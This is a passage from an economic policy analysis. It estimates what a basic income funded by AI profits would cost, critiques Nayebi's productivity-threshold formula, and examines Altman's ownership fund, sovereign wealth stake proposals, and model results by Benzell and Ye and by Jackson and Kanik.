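Both policies would be worth having even if AI fell short of expectations, because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers. They could also grow quickly if Congress wrote the conditions into law in advance. Aid could expand when unemployment stayed above a set level, or share purchases could begin when capital's share of income passed a set threshold. Waiting for proof is risky because the owners of AI might be rich enough by then to block higher taxes. Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center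 Square that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

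## A basic income paid from AI profits

A basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Unlike wage insurance, it would reach people who never find another job. Some heads of technology companies expect AI to pay for one. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the federal government to fund a "Universal High Income", while Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to own a share of what AI produces. Whether AI profits could cover the cost of a basic income depends mostly on how much lost income it is meant to replace.

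### Three aims and their prices

A payment can be designed to keep people out of poverty, to give everyone a typical worker's earnings, or to restore each displaced worker's former earnings. People who argue about the cost often have different aims. Porter (2025), in *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can’t Meet the Challenges*, a Guardian analysis, calculates that paying every US adult $53,000 a year, the median earnings of American workers, would cost over $14 trillion. Santens, in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, answers that a basic income is a floor under people's incomes and was never meant to replace their pay.

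The table compares each cost with US GDP of $33.0 trillion and payroll of $13.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Gross cost is everything the government pays out. Net cost leaves out the part that people pay straight back in tax.

| Aim | Yearly payment | Cost, trillions of dollars | Percent of GDP | Percent of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent poverty | $16,000 per adult, $8,000 per child | 0.78 (net) | 2.4 | 6 |
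| Stay well clear of poverty | $24,000 per adult, $12,000 per child | 1.93 (net) | 5.8 | 14 |
| Replace typical earnings | $53,000 per adult | 14 (gross) | 42 | 104 |
| Replace the former pay of the top quarter of earners | $130,000 per displaced worker | 6 (gross) | 18 | 44 |

(The first two rows use 2024 incomes. The $1.93 trillion was 6.6 percent of GDP that year, and Porter's $14 trillion was about 45 percent when he wrote, but GDP in dollars has grown since.)

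The payment in the second row is about 150 percent of the official poverty line. It is twice the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed in the 2020 presidential campaign. Porter notes that Yang's payment would leave a family of two adults and two children, with no other income, 25 percent below the poverty line.

Replacing typical earnings would cost much more. The $53,000 payment would cost slightly more than the whole national payroll. By comparison, total US tax revenue, including state and local taxes, has not reached 30 percent of GDP since at least the 1960s. Even so, the half of workers who earn more than the median would lose money if the payment replaced their wages, while retired people and others without jobs would gain $53,000 each.

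Restoring former pay costs less because only displaced workers receive it, but it is hard to defend for long. In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 3*, an essay for the advocacy group New Consensus, Exley imagines an accountant collecting $130,000 a year to stay at home while a construction worker next door earns $50,000 for hard physical work. Exley also asks whether the accountant's children would inherit the payment. This is a good reason to make wage replacement temporary, as unemployment insurance is, and to switch to a lower, equal payment after a few years.

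### Gross and net cost

Suppose Maya earns $100,000 a year and Leo earns nothing. The government pays each of them $20,000, for a gross cost of $40,000, and funds this with a 40 percent tax on Maya's pay. Maya pays $40,000 in tax and gets $20,000 back, so the net cost is the $20,000 that moves from her to Leo.

Then an AI system that costs $30,000 a year takes over Maya's job. The wage tax now raises nothing, so somebody else has to fund both payments, and the net cost doubles to $40,000, the same as the gross cost. Maya's former employer saves $70,000 a year, and a 57 percent tax on that saving would cover both payments. But Maya's income after the tax and the payment falls from $80,000 to $20,000.

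The low costs in the first two rows of the table depend on most people having other income. The calculation assumes that the government takes back 50 cents of the payment for each dollar of that income. A single adult who receives $24,000 therefore adds nothing to the net cost once their other income reaches $48,000. If this person loses all other income, the net cost rises by $24,000 a year, and ten million such people would add $240 billion. If nobody had other income, the net cost would equal the gross cost of about $7.3 trillion, or 22 percent of GDP.

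### Whether there would be enough profit to tax

Exley argues that no tax could fund the $6 trillion for displaced high earners. All US corporate profits come to about $4.3 trillion, so even a 100 percent tax would not be enough.

This compares the cost with profits before the layoffs, so it leaves out the $6 trillion in wages that firms would save. The displaced workers would also lose less than that after tax, about $4.4 trillion in take-home pay at the 25.9 percent rate that the richest fifth of households paid in 2022.

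Exley is right that the tax rate would have to be extremely high if AI added no output. By the formula in the previous section, the rate would be 100 percent in that case and 50 percent if AI added $6 trillion of output, equal to 18 percent of GDP.

Exley also objects that competition will destroy AI profits, because anyone with AI tools will be able to copy a successful business and undercut it. This could well happen in many industries, but the money would then go to customers through lower prices, as in the one-firm example in the first section. A tax on profits would miss that money, but a tax on consumption could collect some of it.

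The essay also claims that private ownership would shrink any basic income over time. In its example, the government collects $100 from AI companies and pays it to people, who spend it at those companies. A 90 percent tax then brings back $90, the owners keep $10, and the next round of payments is smaller. Exley says that profits return to circulation today because investment creates jobs, and that AI would end this.

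However, the $10 can return without being paid as wages. An owner who spends it on a yacht or a data centre gives another company $10 of revenue, which the government can tax, even if robots build it. The payments shrink only if owners leave the money unspent and nobody borrows it, which is the weak-demand problem in the Citrini scenario.

### Nayebi's threshold

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asks how productive AI would have to be for a tax on its profits alone to fund a basic income. Each adult would receive $12,000 a year, which is below the poverty line, at a total cost of 11 percent of GDP. Nayebi models the economy as a mix of tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that AI creates no new work.

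The required productivity of AI, as a multiple of today's automation, is

γ = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1/σ) × κ^((σ − 1)/σ))]^σ

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public share of the income from AI capital | 0.145 |
| c | Part of that income spent on running AI and following regulations | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
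| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 |
| κ | Capital stock divided by yearly GDP | 3.28 |

The public share is the effective federal tax rate on corporate income. With saving at 22 percent of GDP a year, growth at 1.1 percent and depreciation at 5.6 percent, the capital stock is 0.22 ÷ (0.011 + 0.056), or 3.28 times annual GDP. The weakest input is the 60 percent for running costs, which Nayebi bases on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins.

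Putting in the numbers gives

0.42^1.52 × 3.28^(−0.52) = 0.146

0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.146) = 13.0

13.0^0.66 = 5.4

Nayebi reports 5.6, presumably from unrounded inputs, and a range of about five to seven. If the government took a third of AI's capital income instead of the present 14.5 percent, the requirement would drop to 3.2. Each further increase in the government's share would lower the requirement by less, so Nayebi sees little reason to nationalise AI companies. A payment of 5 percent of GDP would require 3.3 at the present share and 1.9 at one-third.

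Competition raises the requirement because it reduces profits. Under the paper's assumptions about demand, the formula gives about 3.4 for a monopoly, 4.6 for two equal firms and 5.2 for five. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, which could leave customers and governments dependent on one supplier, but points out that a government that opens the AI market to competition will need another way to share the gains.

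The central result cannot be right, though. The government receives 5.8 cents (0.145 × 0.40) of each dollar of AI capital income. To raise 11 percent of GDP, AI capital income would have to equal 190 percent of GDP, which is impossible because it is only part of national income.

| Public share of AI capital income, percent | AI capital income needed for a payment of 11 percent of GDP | For a payment of 5 percent of GDP |
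|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 190 percent of GDP | 86 percent of GDP |
| 33 | 83 percent of GDP | 38 percent of GDP |
| 50 | 55 percent of GDP | 25 percent of GDP |

The problem is that the model represents better AI as a higher γ, which gives automated tasks more weight in the formula for output without making the machines produce more. When σ is below 1, this lowers output. On Nayebi's inputs, doubling γ with the same capital and workers cuts GDP by about 37 percent. If γ multiplied what machines produce, output would rise, but automated work would become so cheap that capital's share of income would fall. AI profits alone could then never cover a payment of 11 percent of GDP, however productive AI became.

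Nayebi's emphasis on the public share is still justified, and the table supports it more strongly than the formula does. At today's rate, the payment could not be funded even if AI owners received all the income in the economy. The table may overstate the effect of running costs, since most of that 60 percent is income for chipmakers, power companies and others whom the government can also tax. If the government took a third of that money too, AI income of 33 percent of GDP would be enough.

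A payment fixed in dollars would become easier to afford as the economy grew, but only because it would fall behind other incomes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore suggests tying it to total output or to the capital stock. It also notes that equal payments leave the dollar gaps between people's incomes unchanged, so any narrowing comes from the taxes that pay for them.

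### Who owns American companies

If nothing changes, AI profits will go mainly to people who already own shares and businesses. The Federal Reserve estimates that in recent years the richest 1 percent of US households have owned about half of all company shares held by households, the richest 10 percent nearly 90 percent, and the poorer half about 1 percent. These figures exclude shares in workplace pension plans, which are more widely spread. Ownership of private businesses is nearly as concentrated.

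If AI raised after-tax profits by $1 trillion a year and the money followed share ownership, the richest 1 percent would receive about $380,000 per household and the poorer half about $150 per household. The same $1 trillion divided equally would give each adult about $3,800.

### Altman's fund at today's prices

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed changing who owns large companies through a national fund that would distribute shares and cash equally among adults. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Altman expected this to be worth about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults within a decade. That comes to $3.4 trillion a year, or a quarter of today's payroll.

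The US stock market is now worth nearly $80 trillion, on Baker's figure. If private land is still worth the $30 trillion that Altman assumed in 2021, the yearly amount would be

0.025 × 80 + 0.025 × 30 = $2.75 trillion

That is about $10,400 for each of today's roughly 265 million adults. The total equals 8 percent of GDP and a fifth of payroll. The payment would add a lot to a worker's income but would be a poor replacement for lost wages.

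A 2.5 percent annual tax on the value of companies, rather than their profits, would take $2 trillion a year from $80 trillion of shares. That is about 45 percent of current corporate profits, on top of existing taxes. Investors would pay less for shares that carried this tax. If they still wanted the same return and profits didn't change, share prices would fall by about 31 percent, and the tax on companies would raise $1.4 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

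People who sell their shares also give up the future earnings from them. If everyone kept their shares, the public would own 22 percent of the companies after ten years, and at today's profits that stake would earn about $3,700 per adult. But people who had lost their jobs would have to sell their shares to pay the rent. The buyers would mostly be people with savings, so ownership would gradually return to its original distribution.

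Even if the public owned every US corporation, today's profits would not replace wages. Shared equally, the $4.4 trillion that US corporations earn comes to $16,700 per adult before tax. Profits would have to more than triple for each share to match median earnings. That could happen in some of the very fast growth scenarios, but not in the more modest ones.

Altman has since moved further towards ownership. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said he used to be excited about a basic income and would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

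### Public stakes in AI companies

Politicians have taken up similar ideas. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which draws on an article by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want a public fund to hold the shares permanently and borrow against them when it needs cash. Sanders and the political strategist Steve Bannon have called for 50 percent stakes. President Trump has considered accepting shares that companies offer voluntarily.

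AI companies have mostly talked about taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's Amodei, who said in 2025 that sharing the gains would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI has suggested relying more on capital taxes, such as higher rates on corporate income and on the richest people's capital gains.

A tax paid in shares has practical advantages, since it does not require a young company to find cash and it reaches foreign shareholders. But the income would be modest at first. If AI shares earned 5.5 percent of their market value, as US companies as a whole now do, a fund holding $1 trillion of them would receive $55 billion a year, or about $200 per adult.

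The fund might also own the wrong companies. The largest profits could go to chipmakers or firms that use AI, or competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Windfall Trust therefore suggests buying a wider range of shares. It also warns that a government with a large stake in one AI company may protect it from competitors and regulation, and that investors may leave if they expect the government to take shares again. A broad fund that bought shares at market prices, like the one Dynan and colleagues propose, would avoid most of these problems, but the government would first have to raise the money to buy them.

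### A $5,000 basic income under four taxes

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) tested a smaller payment in a 17-region Stanford model of the world economy. In their main scenario, AI makes labour's share of income fall ten times as fast as it otherwise would. Capital's share in the United States rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060, and US GDP in 2050 is more than 70 percent above its baseline.

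The government then pays each recipient $5,000 a year in 2022 dollars, on top of existing benefits. Benzell and Ye describe the recipients as all adults in one passage and all Americans in another. Before adjusting for inflation since 2022, the payments would cost about $1.3 trillion a year for all adults or $1.7 trillion for all Americans, or 4 to 5 percent of today's GDP.

| Tax that pays for it | Effect |
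|---|---|
| Current mix of personal taxes | The lowest-earning 76 percent gain; GDP is 2 to 3 percent lower by 2050 |
| Higher income tax on top earners | Same range for GDP; low earners gain most |
| Tax on consumption | Same range for GDP; low earners gain but pay part of the tax |
| Corporate income tax in one country alone | Every group loses |

The result in the last row is a problem for plans to fund a basic income from AI profits. In the model, highly automated companies can easily move to another country, so a higher corporate tax drives away investment and leaves the government less to tax. This probably overstates the danger for the United States, because data centres, power supplies and customers are hard to move. The result also applies only when a country acts alone, and to a general tax on corporate income rather than a tax on rents alone.

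The payment would be far too small in the model's harsher scenario, in which automation also favours the highest-paid workers. The total pay of the lowest-earning 76 percent then falls from 22 percent of GDP to 4 percent by 2060. Payments of $5,000 to each of them would total about 3 percent of today's GDP.

Benzell and Ye also modeled a policy to help young people build up capital. Until 2030, low and middle earners aged 21 to 35 receive $500 a year and pay a tax on their spending, which pushes them to save. The government returns the tax to them as a lump sum. By the end, they have each saved roughly $50,000 more. Low earners born between 1980 and 2009 benefit, but GDP is 0.5 percent lower by 2050 and 5 percent lower by 2100, and later generations do worse.

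### How the necessary tax changes as AI improves

The right tax may differ early and late in the transition. In Jackson and Kanik's model, everyone stays employed, but AI lowers pay for replaceable workers and raises it for the people who build AI, such as engineers. Jackson and Kanik compare the aim of keeping replaceable workers at their old pay with that of preserving the original ratio between the two groups' incomes.

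In the simplest version, the groups are equal in size, start on equal pay and matter equally to production, and only builders make AI. If A is AI's productivity relative to the point where firms first start using it, the tax rates on builders' wages are

to preserve old pay: 1/√A − 1/A

to share equally: (A − 1) ÷ 2A

| Productivity of AI (A) | GDP (start = 100) | Replaceable workers' wage before transfers (start = 100) | Tax that preserves their old pay, percent | Tax that shares income equally, percent |
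|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 9 | 167 | 33 | 22 | 44 |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 19 | 47 |

(The formulas and figures follow from the paper's equations under these assumptions.)

The tax rate needed to preserve old pay peaks at 25 percent and then falls, because builders' incomes keep growing while the amount to replace can never exceed the old wage. The rate needed for equal shares keeps rising towards 50 percent. A government that promised only to protect former pay would therefore need its highest tax rate in the middle of the transition, when replaceable workers have lost half their wage and GDP has grown by only a quarter.

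The model makes compensation look easier than it would be. In it, nobody works less or leaves the country because of taxes, so the transfers don't reduce output. It also has no capital, so all the gains under competition go to well-paid workers instead of shareholders. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading "builders" broadly enough to include the owners of the chips, energy and land that AI needs. On that reading, a government can tax the gains even when competition leaves AI companies with no profit, which answers part of Exley's objection.

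If a single company controls AI, the government can tax its profits, but those profits are very small when firms first adopt AI, even though replaceable workers are already losing pay. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, a tax on the company's profit can cover the workers' losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first used it. Until then, the government also has to tax the people whose wages AI has raised.
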